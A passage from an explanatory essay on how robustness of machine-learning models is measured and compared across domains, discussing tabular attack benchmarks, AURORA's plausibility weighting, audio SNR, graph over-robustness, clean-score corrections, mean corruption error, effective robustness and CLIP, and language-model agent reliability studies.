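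Some researchers avoid word swaps for this reason. Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Both Domains*, trained versions of CLIP to resist attacks on both pictures and text. Attacks could change each value in a picture by up to 2/255, or edit one character in a text. During training they also banned edits that create a new English word, which would rule out turning "not" into "now". On a news-sorting task, accuracy under a one-character attack rose from 44.5% to 63.3%. A tester can report the model's robust accuracy under each limit, but can't convert one limit into the other to tell whether the text attack was harsher than the picture attack.

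### Tables

A row in a table of loan applications might contain an age in years, an income in euros and a type of employment. An ℓ∞ budget of 1 would allow the age to change by up to one year and the income by up to one euro, but these changes aren't equivalent. Employment type has no numerical scale, so software usually uses one-hot encoding, which gives each category its own column and puts a 1 in the column that applies and a 0 in the others. Reducing the 1 to 0.7 is a small change in the ℓp sense, but the result doesn't represent any type of employment.

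In their 2025 review of attacks on tables, Dyrmishi and colleagues list further restrictions. An attacker can't alter some columns, such as a date of birth. Other columns have to obey rules that link them. If total debt is the sum of mortgage debt and credit card debt, for example, raising one figure alone creates an impossible row. A valid change may also alter the correct answer. Switching an applicant from employed to unemployed changes only one entry, but a bank would be right to reconsider the loan.

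Rescaling only partly solves the problem of units. *TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) tested five attacks, plus random noise, on four types of model and 11 datasets, after rescaling every numerical column so that its lowest value became 0 and its highest 1. A limit of 0.3 then lets an attacker change each numerical value by up to 30% of its column's range. In an invented dataset where incomes run from 0 to 100,000 euros, that is 30,000 euros. Adding one applicant who earns a million would raise the limit to 300,000 euros, although the other applicants' incomes have not changed.

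He and colleagues therefore measure how noticeable an attack is in four ways:

- proximity, the ℓ2 distance between the original and altered rows;
- sparsity, the share of columns changed;
- deviation, the share of altered rows that a statistical test flags as outliers, given how the columns normally vary together;
- sensitivity, the size of the changes relative to each column's usual spread.

Attacks that succeeded equally often could score quite differently on these measures. On Adult, a dataset of census records, almost every row altered by the three ℓ∞ attacks was an outlier. For DeepFool, which searches for a small ℓ2 change, between 20% and 46% of altered rows were outliers, depending on the model. The attacks also mainly changed numerical columns. On the two datasets with mostly categorical columns, four of the five attacks changed at most about 1% of those columns when they targeted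 neural networks. High robust accuracy against those four attacks would therefore be poor evidence that a model can withstand changes to categorical data, such as a false job title.

The benchmark combines the four measures into one score, where lower means less noticeable, and DeepFool best balances a low score with attack success. The score is a harmonic mean, which small values dominate. He and colleagues chose it so that a weakness on one measure would show, but because small values are the good ones here, it hides weaknesses instead. An attack with 0.01 on one measure and 0.6 on the other three has a harmonic mean of about 0.04, compared with an ordinary average of 0.45. DeepFool's separate results for distance and outliers are more convincing than its combined score.

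Tables are far from having an equivalent of 8/255, as the benchmark's standard budget shows. For each model and dataset, He and colleagues found the budget at which an attack stopped becoming more successful. Because these budgets varied so much, they call direct comparison between models and datasets "methodologically unsound". They chose the most frequent value as the standard, which was 0.3 for the three ℓ∞ attacks. This makes the attacks easier to compare, but the value is based on attack success rather than on a judgement about which changes leave the correct answer the same.

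Default settings for image attacks can also give misleading results. One attack's success rate against a model trained on breast cancer data fell from about 35% to almost zero as the budget grew to its maximum, even though a larger budget can't make an attack harder. The attack's steps were too large, and the drop disappeared with smaller and more numerous steps.

### AURORA's plausibility threshold

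In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) instead use their open-source tool, AURORA, which lets attacks run and then discounts those that produce implausible rows.

AURORA's distance mixes two formulas. For numerical columns it uses the straight-line distance after rescaling, and for categories it uses the Hamming distance, which counts the positions that differ. Replacing one category with another turns a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1, so it adds 2. The largest distance that counts as plausible is:

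T = 2C + sum of |median| over the numerical columns

C is the number of categorical columns. If an altered row lies beyond T, the tool adds a penalty of T/10 × C to its distance for each invalid feature, such as a connection that uses two protocols at once. It then gives the attack a weight that depends on x, the amount by which the distance exceeds T:

- if x = 0, the weight is 1;
- if x is between 0 and T, the weight is 1 − 0.9x/T;
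- if x is greater than T, the weight is T ÷ (20(x − T/2)).

An attack at twice the threshold therefore counts for a tenth of its face value, and the weight keeps falling after that. The final score is:

robustness score = 100 − (S + M + D)/3

S is the weighted success rate of attacks that aim for a particular wrong answer, M is the weighted share of predictions that change, and D is the percentage of clean accuracy lost. AURORA doesn't apply the weight to D.

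In a case study, Silva and colleagues tested a model that detects network intrusions. The model used two numerical columns (the bytes sent and the longest gap between packets) and two categorical ones (the protocol and the state of the connection). It scored 99.3% on 1,000 unperturbed records. They ran image-style attacks in their original form, then ran versions that repaired the categories afterwards, along with A2PM, an attack already suited to tables.

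| Attacks | Score averaged over attacks | Score against the strongest attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Suited to tables | 65 | 13 |
| Original form | 83 | 73 |

In its original form, the HopSkipJump attack changed 81.8% of the predictions, but its typical distance was 147 and the threshold was about 4, so its weight was roughly 0.0014 and the 81.8% counted as 0.12%. The repaired version changed only 42.9% of predictions but kept its full weight. Discounting the impossible rows seems right, but it also gives a reassuring score to a tester who uses unsuitable attacks. Silva and colleagues warn against reading the score of 83 as a measure of the model's robustness.

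Because D is unweighted, nearly all of the 27 points that the model lost against the strongest original attacks came from lower accuracy on rows that could never occur. If the weight reduces S and M to almost nothing, the score can't fall much below 67, which AURORA labels "robust". The average also overstates robustness because it includes an attack that changed no predictions.

The threshold isn't comparable between datasets, because it grows by 2 with every categorical column, whatever the column means. The weight depends on the ratio of distance to threshold, so it has no units and can be compared in a limited sense. The table below applies the formula to two of the datasets in TabAttackBench, assuming numerical values between 0 and 1.

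| Dataset | Categorical columns | Numerical columns | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network intrusions (AURORA's case study) | 2 | 2 | about 4 |
| Adult (census records) | 8 | 6 | 16 to 22 |
| Phoneme (speech sounds) | 0 | 5 | 0 to 5 |

On Adult, an attacker could move all six numerical columns from one end of their range to the other, a distance of about 2.4, and remain far below the threshold. On Phoneme, the threshold depends entirely on the medians. If a tester rescaled the columns so that their medians were zero, the threshold would also be zero and every change would count as implausible. AURORA also calculates the medians from the rows that an attack exploited, so the threshold differs slightly between attacks on the same data, from 4.02 to 4.07 in the case study.

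The threshold is loose even within one dataset, because replacing every category in a row gives a distance of 2C, which never exceeds it. The repaired HopSkipJump attack had a typical distance of 4.0, the same as changing both categories, and passed in full. AURORA would also accept the switch from employed to unemployed. It is better at catching malformed rows than rows whose correct answer has changed. Silva and colleagues leave to future work the rules that link columns.

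### Sound

A digital recording does consist of numbers on one scale, since each number gives the air pressure at one instant. The difficulty is that people hear noise in relation to the sounds around it. Engineers therefore use the signal-to-noise ratio, in decibels:

SNR = 10 log₁₀(signal power ÷ noise power) = 20 log₁₀(‖x‖₂ ÷ ‖δ‖₂)

Here x is the original recording and δ is the added noise. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 decibels, the signal has 100 times the power of the noise, and a lower ratio means a harsher test. An ℓ2 budget limits only ‖δ‖₂. If a speaker's recorded signal has a tenth of the amplitude, the same noise lowers the ratio from 20 decibels to 0 within the same budget.

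The ratio is an average over the whole recording, so it can conceal a short burst of loud noise. A steady hiss at 20 decibels is fairly faint, but if the same noise energy falls within a hundredth of the recording, the noise there is as powerful as the average speech and could cover a word such as "not". The ratio also can't measure the effect of an unfamiliar accent or a fast talker, because neither adds noise.

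### Graphs

A graph is a set of items joined by links, such as research papers joined by citations. A model might classify each paper by topic, using both its text and its links. Testers usually limit how many links an attacker may add or remove (an ℓ0 budget). People can't easily inspect a large graph to see whether an altered paper still belongs to the same topic.

In *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (2023), Gosch, Sturm and colleagues avoided this problem by using artificial graphs. They wrote the rules that generated the items and links, so they could calculate any item's most likely class before and after an attack. They connected items, which had about four links on average, to members of the other class and counted how often the most likely class changed.

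| Links added | Class changed, when an item's own features are a weak guide | Class changed, when its features are a strong guide |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 25.7% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 46.8% | 1.7% |
| 4 | 66.6% | 3.4% |

Altering up to three links can change the right answer for nearly half the items when features are weak, but hardly ever does when they are strong. A suitable limit on alterations therefore depends on how much the links matter in the dataset, as well as on the domain.

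Gosch and colleagues use the term over-robustness for a model that keeps its answer after the correct one has changed. Tramèr and colleagues found the same fault in digit classifiers. For one common graph model, over-robustness made up 30.3% of the robustness measured with a weak attack and 11.4% of that measured with a stronger one. Strong attacks ranked the models in the same order with or without a correction for over-robustness, so the usual tests may be adequate for choosing between models even when their absolute figures are too high. Real graphs are harder to assess because nobody knows the rules that generated them. In one citation network, a typical paper with one link kept its predicted topic after more than ten changes to its links, which Gosch and colleagues suspect is partly over-robustness.

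### Games and control

In a game, the input that causes trouble is often another player, like the adversary that beat KataGo, so there is no original input from which to measure a change. Counting the positions in which the adversary and a normal player would choose different moves is a poor measure of the distance between their strategies, because one unusual early move can make every later position new, while many other differences hardly matter. It is also unclear whose play is normal, since beginners, champions and programs all play differently.

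The assumption that the right answer stays the same also fails in games, because a good reply depends on what the opponent has just done. A program that ignored the opponent's changes would usually play worse. A tester can reasonably expect only the result, such as the share of games won, to stay stable.

Control problems, such as steering a robot, fall between games and pictures. A tester can limit the error in each sensor reading, but the readings may be in degrees, metres and metres per second, like the mixed columns of a table. The total error also grows with the number of moments counted. For ten rescaled sensors, an error of ε in every reading has an ℓ2 length of about 3.2ε at one moment and 100ε over 1,000 moments. Errors can also build up because each action affects what the robot senses next.

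A limit on sensor error doesn't cover a heavier load, a slippery floor or a hostile opponent. Testers can limit an opponent's resources, such as its number of practice games, but that measures the effort an attack takes, not how far it departs from normal play.

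## How should a drop in score be corrected for the clean score?

Even if testers agreed that a change to a text was exactly as severe as a change to a picture, they would still have to compare the resulting drops in score, and models in different domains rarely start from the same clean score. A ten-point drop means something different for a model that started at 99% than for one that started at 60%. Testers can correct for this in several ways, and their choice can decide which model looks more robust.

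### Four formulas, two rankings

Suppose a digit reader chooses among ten digits and a spam filter chooses between two labels. All classes are equally common, so guessing would score 10% on digits and 50% on spam. Under equally severe changes, the digit reader's score falls from 95% to 80% and the spam filter's from 80% to 66%. In the formulas below, c is the clean score, s is the score under the change and g is the score from guessing.

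| Measure | Formula | Digit reader | Spam filter | Looks more robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute drop | c − s | 15 points | 14 points | Spam filter |
| Accuracy ratio | s ÷ c | 0.84 | 0.83 | Digit reader |
| Growth in error | (1 − s) ÷ (1 − c) | 4.0 times | 1.7 times | Spam filter |
| Chance-corrected ratio | (s − g) ÷ (c − g) | 0.82 | 0.53 | Digit reader |

Each formula suits a different user. The absolute drop counts extra mistakes, 150 per thousand inputs for the digit reader and 140 for the filter, which matters to someone who loses money on each one. Growth in error matters more to an office with just enough staff to correct the usual number of mistakes. But growth in error is very sensitive near a perfect score. A model that falls from 99.9% to 99.5% loses less than half a point but makes five times as many errors, a larger increase than the digit reader's.

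The accuracy ratio gives the share of the clean score that remains, and the chance-corrected ratio gives the share of the skill beyond guessing that remains. The spam filter keeps 83% of its score but only about half of its skill, because tossing a coin would score 50%. The chance-corrected ratio seems the fairest of the four for comparing tasks with different numbers of classes, but it needs an agreed guessing score. If 90% of messages are legitimate, a filter that passes everything scores 90%, and the tester has to decide whether that counts as guessing. Another problem is that attacks can push accuracy below the guessing score, which makes the ratio negative.

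All four formulas rank two models in the same order if the models have the same clean score and the same guessing score. Within one task, a tester can therefore avoid the problem by comparing models with equal clean scores, or by estimating what a model with the same clean score would usually achieve, as effective robustness does. Between tasks, the guessing scores often differ as well.

### Averaging the ratio over many budgets

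Kunhardt, Deza and Poggio (2021), in *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness*, apply the accuracy ratio to a whole curve. They plot accuracy under attack, f(ε), against the perturbation budget and calculate the area under the curve between a lowest budget ε₀ and a highest budget ε₁:

R = (1 ÷ [f(ε₀) × (ε₁ − ε₀)]) × ∫ f(ε) dε, from ε₀ to ε₁

Dividing the area by the width of the interval gives the average accuracy. Dividing that by f(ε₀), which is the clean score when ε₀ is zero, gives the average accuracy ratio. A value of 1 means that the attacks did not lower accuracy at any budget, and a value near 0 means that the model misclassified nearly every attacked picture.

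When ε₀ is zero and the curve is exact, R is also the average size of the smallest harmful perturbation across the inputs that the model initially gets right, as a fraction of ε₁. Any size above ε₁ counts as ε₁. The invented classifiers A and B, with clean scores of 90% and 80%, illustrate the calculation.

| Budgets (brightness steps) | Average accuracy of A | Average accuracy of B | R of A | R of B |
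|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 8 | 55% | 71% | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| 0 to 20 | 31% | 29% | 0.34 | 0.36 |

Over the wider interval, A has the higher average accuracy but B has the higher R, so dividing by the clean score reverses the ranking. B's score also falls from 0.89 to 0.36 when the tester extends the interval, although B has not changed. Two values of R are therefore comparable only if the testers used equivalent intervals. Matching intervals between domains requires a common scale for the size of a change.

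Kunhardt and colleagues tested whether some kinds of picture and task produce more robust models than others. They trained three types of network on MNIST digits and on CIFAR-10 objects: LeNet, a small early image network; ResNet50, a much deeper one; and a simple network with one hidden layer. They trained each type 20 times per dataset, with matching random starting weights, and enlarged the digits to the CIFAR-10 format so that the same networks could process both.

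To separate the effects of the pictures and the task, they also blended each digit with a CIFAR-10 picture in equal parts. Some networks learned to name the digit in the blend, and others learned to name the object. The table gives the average R of the fully trained ResNet50 networks for budgets from 0 to 0.3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

| Pictures | Task | R |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Name the digit | 0.57 |
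| CIFAR-10 | Name the object | 0.14 |
| Blended | Name the digit | 0.30 |
| Blended | Name the object | 0.08 |

Robustness depended on both the task and the pictures. Networks that named digits were more robust than networks that named objects on the same blended pictures. Digit networks were also more robust on plain digits than on blended ones. These differences were statistically significant, and the other two types of network showed the same pattern. Training on one dataset before the other had mixed effects.

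Correcting for the clean score hardly affects these conclusions. ResNet50 reached about 99% on MNIST and 80% on CIFAR-10, so dividing by the clean score can change the comparison by a factor of only about 1.2, whereas the two values of R differ by a factor of four. Networks that named plain digits had about the same clean score as those that named blended digits, so that comparison needs no correction.

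The stage of training had a larger effect. After one pass through the training data, ResNet50's R was 0.24 on MNIST and 0.22 on CIFAR-10, not a significant difference. On CIFAR-10 it then fell to 0.06 after 50 passes and rose to 0.14 after 125. A single R value for a dataset can therefore depend a good deal on when the researchers stopped training.

### What the normalised area leaves out

Kunhardt and colleagues point out that their correction assumes equal guessing scores. MNIST and CIFAR-10 both have ten classes, but a comparison between a two-class and a ten-class dataset would be misleading. They suggest that d′, a measure from signal detection theory, might provide a better correction. It expresses how well an observer can tell signals apart in standard deviations rather than in percentage points. For a two-class model that does equally well on both classes:

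d′ = 2 × z(accuracy)

Here z converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. The spam filter's d′ would fall from about 1.7 to 0.8, and this loss of roughly half is close to the chance-corrected result. Calculating d′ for a model with ten classes requires further assumptions about how the model chooses between them. The tester also still has to decide whether to compare differences or ratios of d′.

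Correcting for guessing would also be awkward in this experiment because the attack was not random. The simple network's R on CIFAR-10 was 0.034, so its average accuracy over the interval was at most 3.4%, well below the 10% expected from guessing.

Other limits come from the attack. Kunhardt and colleagues used only the fast gradient sign method, which checks whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the model's error, then moves every value by the full budget in a single step. They chose it because it took little compute and fooled their undefended networks, but they acknowledge that it isn't considered strong. On some CIFAR-10 curves, accuracy rose again at large budgets. True robust accuracy can't rise as the budget grows, so the area under those curves is too large.

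They ask whether a stronger attack would widen the gap between the datasets, but it could also narrow it, since the MNIST networks' scores can drop further. The interval is another reason for caution, because it extends to about ten times the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255, and researchers seldom use most of those budgets for colour pictures. A network that kept its full clean score up to that limit and failed completely beyond it would have an R of only about 0.1.

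### Robots and a fixed maximum

The same calculation works for any task with a score. *ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) applies it to simulated robots controlled by world models, which learn to predict how their surroundings will respond and use the predictions to learn how to act. The paper tests four related controllers on 20 tasks. Ten involve a robot arm and are scored by success rate. The other ten, from the DeepMind Control Suite, include balancing a pole and walking, and are scored out of 1,000. The attacks alter the images the controller sees, within an ℓ∞ budget.

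Zhang and colleagues call their measure a "clean-normalized" area under the curve, but they divide by the highest possible score (1,000 or 1) rather than by each controller's clean score. A controller that scores 859 out of 1,000 without attack can therefore reach only about 0.86, even if attacks don't lower its score. The table shows the results on the Control Suite under random noise, and its last column divides each controller's average by its own clean score.

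| Controller | Clean score | Area ÷ fixed maximum | Area ÷ own clean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2-Dreamer | 929 | 0.819 | 0.882 |
| Dreamer | 943 | 0.804 | 0.852 |
| Dreamer-InfoNCE | 903 | 0.763 | 0.845 |
| Dreamer-Pro | 859 | 0.597 | 0.695 |

The order stays the same, but most of the gap between Dreamer and Dreamer-InfoNCE disappears. Under an attack on the controllers' internal predictions, the gap between the two shrinks from 0.020 to 0.003. Much of Dreamer's apparent advantage in robustness comes from its better clean score. Dreamer-Pro is still clearly the weakest, so its low score isn't due only to its clean performance.

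A fixed maximum is reasonable for a buyer who wants to know how well a controller will perform under attack, whatever the reason. But it doesn't isolate robustness, and neither version corrects for the score a controller would get by moving at random, which is the equivalent of guessing here.

The budget axis also omits the timing of the attack. On four of the Control Suite tasks, R2-Dreamer averaged 0.58 when Zhang and colleagues altered every image and 0.94 when they altered every fourth one, with the same budgets. Altering the first half of an episode lowered the average more (to 0.75) than altering the second half (to 0.81), probably because early errors stay in the controller's memory.

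### Ratios that stop at 1

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, use accuracy ratios for agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with tools such as web browsers and databases. Robustness is one of four aspects of reliability in the study, and it covers accidental changes, not attacks. They measure it with three ratios of the same form:

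robustness = min(accuracy under the change ÷ clean accuracy, 1)

Taking the minimum keeps the ratio from exceeding 1 when an agent does better under the change. The study covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents worked on 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web browsing and several steps of reasoning, and on 26 airline customer-service tasks from the τ-bench benchmark. Rabanser and colleagues left out the other 24 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them.

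- For fault robustness, they made tools fail, for example with timeouts and server errors.
- For environment robustness, they renamed data fields and changed the format of dates and times.
- For prompt robustness, they had a language model reword each instruction five times in the style of a hurried user, with typing errors and abbreviations.

Most models scored close to 1 for robustness to faults and to changes in the environment. Prompt robustness varied much more. When instructions were reworded, most leading models still did well on the airline customer-service tasks, but several lost a good deal of accuracy on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that this is because the airline tasks allow only a few sensible actions, whereas an agent that slightly misreads a GAIA question may start a completely different web search.

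The high scores for faults may be due more to the test than to the agents. Each tool call had a 20% chance of triggering a fault, but the testing software tried up to three times to recover, with success rates of 30%, 50% and 70%. Each call therefore had only about a 2% chance (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) of exposing the agent to a fault. An agent that made ten calls per task would meet no faults in about four-fifths of its tasks. The study acknowledges that its changes to the environment cover only some of those that agents meet in use.

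Clamping prevents a gain under one kind of change from hiding a loss under another when a tester averages the three ratios. But it also discards information. An agent that improves from 50% to 60% with reworded instructions gets the same score as one that stays at 50%, even though the improvement suggests that the original instructions were unclear and that the clean score was too low.

Clamping also turns random variation into an apparent loss. Suppose an agent completes 13 of the 26 airline tasks, and a change has no real effect on it. By luck, the agent might complete 12 tasks in one test under the change and 14 in another. The unclamped ratios are 0.92 and 1.08, which average 1, but the clamped ratios are 0.92 and 1, which average 0.96. Running each task several times, as Rabanser and colleagues did, reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. Reporting the unclamped ratio with its margin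 of error would avoid it.

Even an unclamped ratio compares only totals. An agent could complete 13 of 26 tasks with the original instructions and the other 13 with the reworded ones, and its ratio would be 1.

### Which clean score?

All these corrections assume that the clean score is a fair standard. That is reasonable when a tester alters existing inputs, because the same questions or pictures appear in both tests. Under a distribution shift, inputs from the new population may be harder, in which case the drop reflects both their difficulty and the model's failure to adapt to them.

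Suppose a model learns to find tumours using scans from three hospitals. It scores 90% on new scans from those hospitals, which is its clean score, and 72% at a fourth, where the scanner is older and the images are blurry. A second model, trained on scans from the fourth hospital, scores 80% there. The first model's 72% is 80% of its own clean score, but 90% of what a model trained for the fourth hospital can achieve. By the second comparison, 10 of the 18 lost points come from the harder scans and 8 from the shift.

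WILDS, a benchmark that Koh, Sagawa and colleagues published in 2021, had to deal with this problem in several domains at once. Its datasets include wildlife photographs, tissue scans, product reviews, computer code and molecules, and each has a realistic shift, such as new camera locations or new hospitals. The benchmark distinguishes three comparators:

- a model trained and tested on the original population;
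- a model trained and tested on the new population;
- a model trained on a mixture of both and tested on the new one.

Training on the new population controls for its difficulty but needs many labelled examples, and a model trained on fewer would set too low a standard. Training on a mixture of the original and new populations needs fewer new examples. Comparing against the original population is easiest because the tester already has the data, but it doesn't control for difficulty. WILDS uses different comparators for different datasets, depending partly on the data available, and different performance metrics, including accuracy and correlation. Drops on its molecule and photograph datasets are therefore not on a common scale.

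The choice of a clean version is also less obvious than it looks for language models. Rabanser and colleagues use the benchmark's wording, but a customer's hurried message is just as genuine an instruction. If no wording should be treated as the standard, a tester can measure whether the answer stays the same across all the wordings.

### Does robustness simply follow performance?

Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) take that approach in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* and argue that robustness largely follows from being good at the task. They tested nine openly available language models on 100 questions from each of six datasets, which ranged from judging whether film reviews were positive to answering graduate-level science questions. Each model answered every question under 24 conditions, which combined two wordings, two numbers of worked examples, three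 levels of irrelevant characters and two settings for the randomness of the model's output. A model counted as robust on a question only if it gave the same answer all 24 times.

Across models and datasets, performance explained 92.4% of the variation in robustness. On the film reviews, every model scored between 95% and 97% and answered between 81% and 94% of the questions consistently. Average performance and robustness across datasets were also correlated, at 0.91, in an existing benchmark of questions about tables. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues conclude that researchers could put less emphasis on measuring robustness, because it is likely to improve as models master each task.

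Part of this relationship is arithmetic. The share of questions a model answers correctly all 24 times can't exceed its average score, so its robustness can exceed its performance only if it also repeats the same wrong answers. To show that the relationship isn't only arithmetic, Ashury-Tahan and colleagues compare the models with a random baseline. If a model is right 97% of the time and its mistakes fall at random, it will be right all 24 times on about 48% of the questions (0.97²⁴). The models were far more consistent than that. But mistakes rarely fall at random, since a confusing review is likely to mislead a model however the question is worded. Beating this baseline shows that mistakes cluster on certain questions, which isn't strong evidence that skill produces robustness.

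The 92.4% figure is also due in large part to the wide gap between easy and hard datasets, whose average scores range from 45% to 97%. Models with similar scores on the same dataset can still differ considerably in consistency. On a set of yes-or-no reading questions, the performance scores of two OpenAI models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, were within a point of each other, but the larger model was consistent on 78% of questions and the smaller on 56%. With 100 questions, chance would seldom produce a gap that large. Anyone choosing between them would learn something from the robustness test that the performance scores don't show.

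The table benchmark's financial questions are an even clearer exception, since the model with the lowest performance (4%) had the highest robustness score (0.63). The benchmark measures how much a model's score on each question varies, so a model that is always wrong counts as perfectly stable. Similarly, a classifier that gives every input the same answer scores well on consistency measures.

Rabanser and colleagues' agent study only partly supports the idea that robustness depends on task difficulty. Robustness to faults and to changes in the environment showed no clear relationship with GAIA's three difficulty levels. Prompt robustness, the kind closest to what Ashury-Tahan and colleagues measured, varied more across the levels. The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because an accuracy ratio can stay at 1 while many individual answers change.

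Ashury-Tahan and colleagues limit their conclusion to mild changes that preserve meaning and leave strong attacks to future work. The image results of Robey and colleagues suggest that the conclusion would not extend to attacks, since their ordinary classifier had a clean score of 94% but a robust accuracy of about 1%. Mastering a task seems to give a model much of the robustness it needs against rewording but very little against deliberate attacks.

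## What does comparison with reference models correct for?

A tester can also correct a score by running other models on the same test. Image researchers mainly do this with mean corruption error, which corrects for the difficulty of each kind of change, and effective robustness, which corrects for the clean score.

### Dividing by AlexNet's errors

The 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C are not equally hard. Fog tends to hide an object more than extra brightness does. Hendrycks and Dietterich adjust for this by dividing a model's errors on each corruption by those of AlexNet, an image network from 2012:

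CE(c) = sum of E(s, c) over the five severities ÷ the same sum for AlexNet

Here E(s, c) is the share of pictures the model gets wrong at severity s of corruption c. Mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of CE over the 15 corruptions. Lower is better: AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and ResNet-50 scores 76.7%.

The choice of reference model affects how much each corruption counts. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) lists AlexNet's errors, which range from 56% for brightness to 92% for impulse noise (random coloured specks). Removing one point of error on brightness therefore improves mCE about 1.6 times as much as removing one point on impulse noise. This can change how models rank, as it does for two invented models tested on only these two corruptions.

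| Model | Brightness error | Impulse noise error | Plain average | Average after dividing by AlexNet's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56% | 92% | 74% | 100% |
| P | 30% | 70% | 50% | 65% |
| Q | 38% | 60% | 49% | 67% |

The choice of baseline can change which model wins. Here P wins with AlexNet as the reference, but Q wins with a baseline that is always wrong, which gives the plain average. Hendrycks and Dietterich write that any baseline will do, even one that is always wrong, and that is true if the aim is only to have a fixed standard.

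Making fewer errors on clean pictures also lowers a model's mean corruption error (mCE). ResNet-50 gets 24% of clean pictures wrong and AlexNet 44%, so ResNet-50 would have the lower mCE even if corruptions added the same number of errors to both. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore define a relative mCE, which replaces each error rate with its increase over the model's clean error. By this measure ResNet-50 scores about 105%, slightly worse than AlexNet. Relative mCE still compares absolute drops in accuracy, so it shares their weaknesses.

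AlexNet can only classify images, so speech or text would need a different reference model. In speech recognition, an mCE of 77% would mean about 23% fewer errors than the reference system, and a tester who chose a weak reference would make every newer system look robust.

### Measuring the gain over a trend

Effective robustness uses a group of reference models instead of one. Taori and colleagues define it as:

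effective robustness = accuracy under the shift − β(clean score)

The function β gives the accuracy that reference models with the same clean score would be expected to reach under the shift. In the imagined pair, one model falls from 80% to 75% and the other from 90% to 76%. Suppose reference models that start at 80% usually fall to 70%, and those that start at 90% usually fall to 81%. The first model is then 5 points above its expected accuracy and the second is 5 points below. The first model would still rank higher with a different baseline, as long as β rises by more than one point between clean scores of 80% and 90%.

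To find β for ImageNet, Taori and colleagues tested 78 standard models, which had no special training for robustness. They plotted accuracy under the shift against clean accuracy and fitted a straight line after rescaling both axes:

logit(β(x)) = w × logit(x) + b, where logit(x) = ln(x ÷ (1 − x))

The slope w and the intercept b come from the fit. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) explains the rescaling. Accuracy can't go below 0% or above 100%, so a straight line through raw percentages can hold only over a limited range. The logit scale has no such limits and stretches the two ends, so the step from 98% to 99% is about 18 times as long as the step from 50% to 51%. Miller and colleagues use the closely related probit scale, the same conversion into standard deviations used to calculate d′. They found much more precise linear trends with either scale than with raw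 percentages.

Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP*, fitted a line to Taori and colleagues' results, averaged over five natural shifts from ImageNet. The slope is 0.76 and the intercept −1.49. For a model with a clean score of 75%:

- logit(0.75) = ln 3 ≈ 1.10
- 0.76 × 1.10 − 1.49 ≈ −0.65
- converting −0.65 back to an accuracy gives about 34%.

A model that scored 50% under these shifts would therefore have an effective robustness of about 16 points. One that scored 34% would have an effective robustness of zero, even though its accuracy had fallen by 41 points. Zero means the model is as fragile as the reference models, so a buyer also needs to see its accuracy under the shift.

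A model can also have positive effective robustness and still be less accurate on the shifted data than a standard model. Taori and colleagues tested models trained to resist attacks on video frames, scoring each model on its worst answer among neighbouring frames. On one video dataset, these models averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness, but the ResNet-50 versions were on average 8.5 points less accurate on those frames than the same network without that training. Their accuracy on clean data had also fallen, which lowered the accuracy expected of them on the frames.

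For this reason, Taori and colleagues also report relative robustness, which is the accuracy under the shift with a robustness method minus the accuracy without it. (This differs from both the accuracy ratio and relative mCE.) They consider a method useful only if both effective and relative robustness are positive.

### The case of CLIP

Effective robustness became prominent largely because of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with descriptions. CLIP learned from captioned pictures on the web, and it can classify ImageNet pictures without training on ImageNet. The table applies the line above to accuracies that Crabbé and colleagues report. In the table, "fine-tuning" means further training on ImageNet.

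| Model | Clean score | Under shift | Expected under shift | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet labels | 70% | 30% | 30% | 0 points |
| ResNet-50 CLIP, trained on captioned ImageNet pictures | 28% | 10% | 10% | 0 points |
| ResNet-50 CLIP, OpenAI's training data | 60% | 44% | 23% | 21 points |
| The same, fine-tuned | 76% | 43% | 35% | 8 points |
| Larger CLIP (ViT-L-14), OpenAI's training data | 75% | 72% | 34% | 38 points |
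| The same, fine-tuned | 85% | 67% | 46% | 21 points |

The models in the first two rows have very different clean scores but the same effective robustness, as they should if the comparison corrects for clean accuracy. Fine-tuning raises the larger model's clean score by ten points and lowers its accuracy under the shifts by five.

Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, investigated where CLIP's gains come from. They recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet photographs from Flickr. They then trained one network on the pictures with this text, as CLIP was, and another on the same pictures with ordinary labels. The network trained with text had no more effective robustness than the one trained with labels. They conclude that CLIP's gains come almost entirely from its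 more diverse training pictures.

### Tests on language

Researchers have found similar trends for models that answer questions about a passage of text. SQuAD is a large set of such questions, based on Wikipedia articles. In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) made four new test sets by repeating the procedure that produced SQuAD, and ran more than 100 existing models on them. They report F1 scores, which measure the overlap between the words of the model's answer and those of a correct one. R² is the share of the variation in new scores that a straight line accounts for.

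| New test set | Slope of the trend | R² | Average drop, models | Average drop, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.92 | 0.99 | 1.5 points | not given |
| New York Times | 1.02 | 0.97 | 3.8 points | 0.1 points |
| Reddit | 1.19 | 0.90 | 14.0 points | 2.9 points |
| Amazon reviews | 1.36 | 0.89 | 17.4 points | 3.0 points |

People lost only three points on the Amazon questions, so harder questions can't explain most of the models' 17-point drop. Effective robustness, which compares a model only with the trend across models, would treat that drop as normal.

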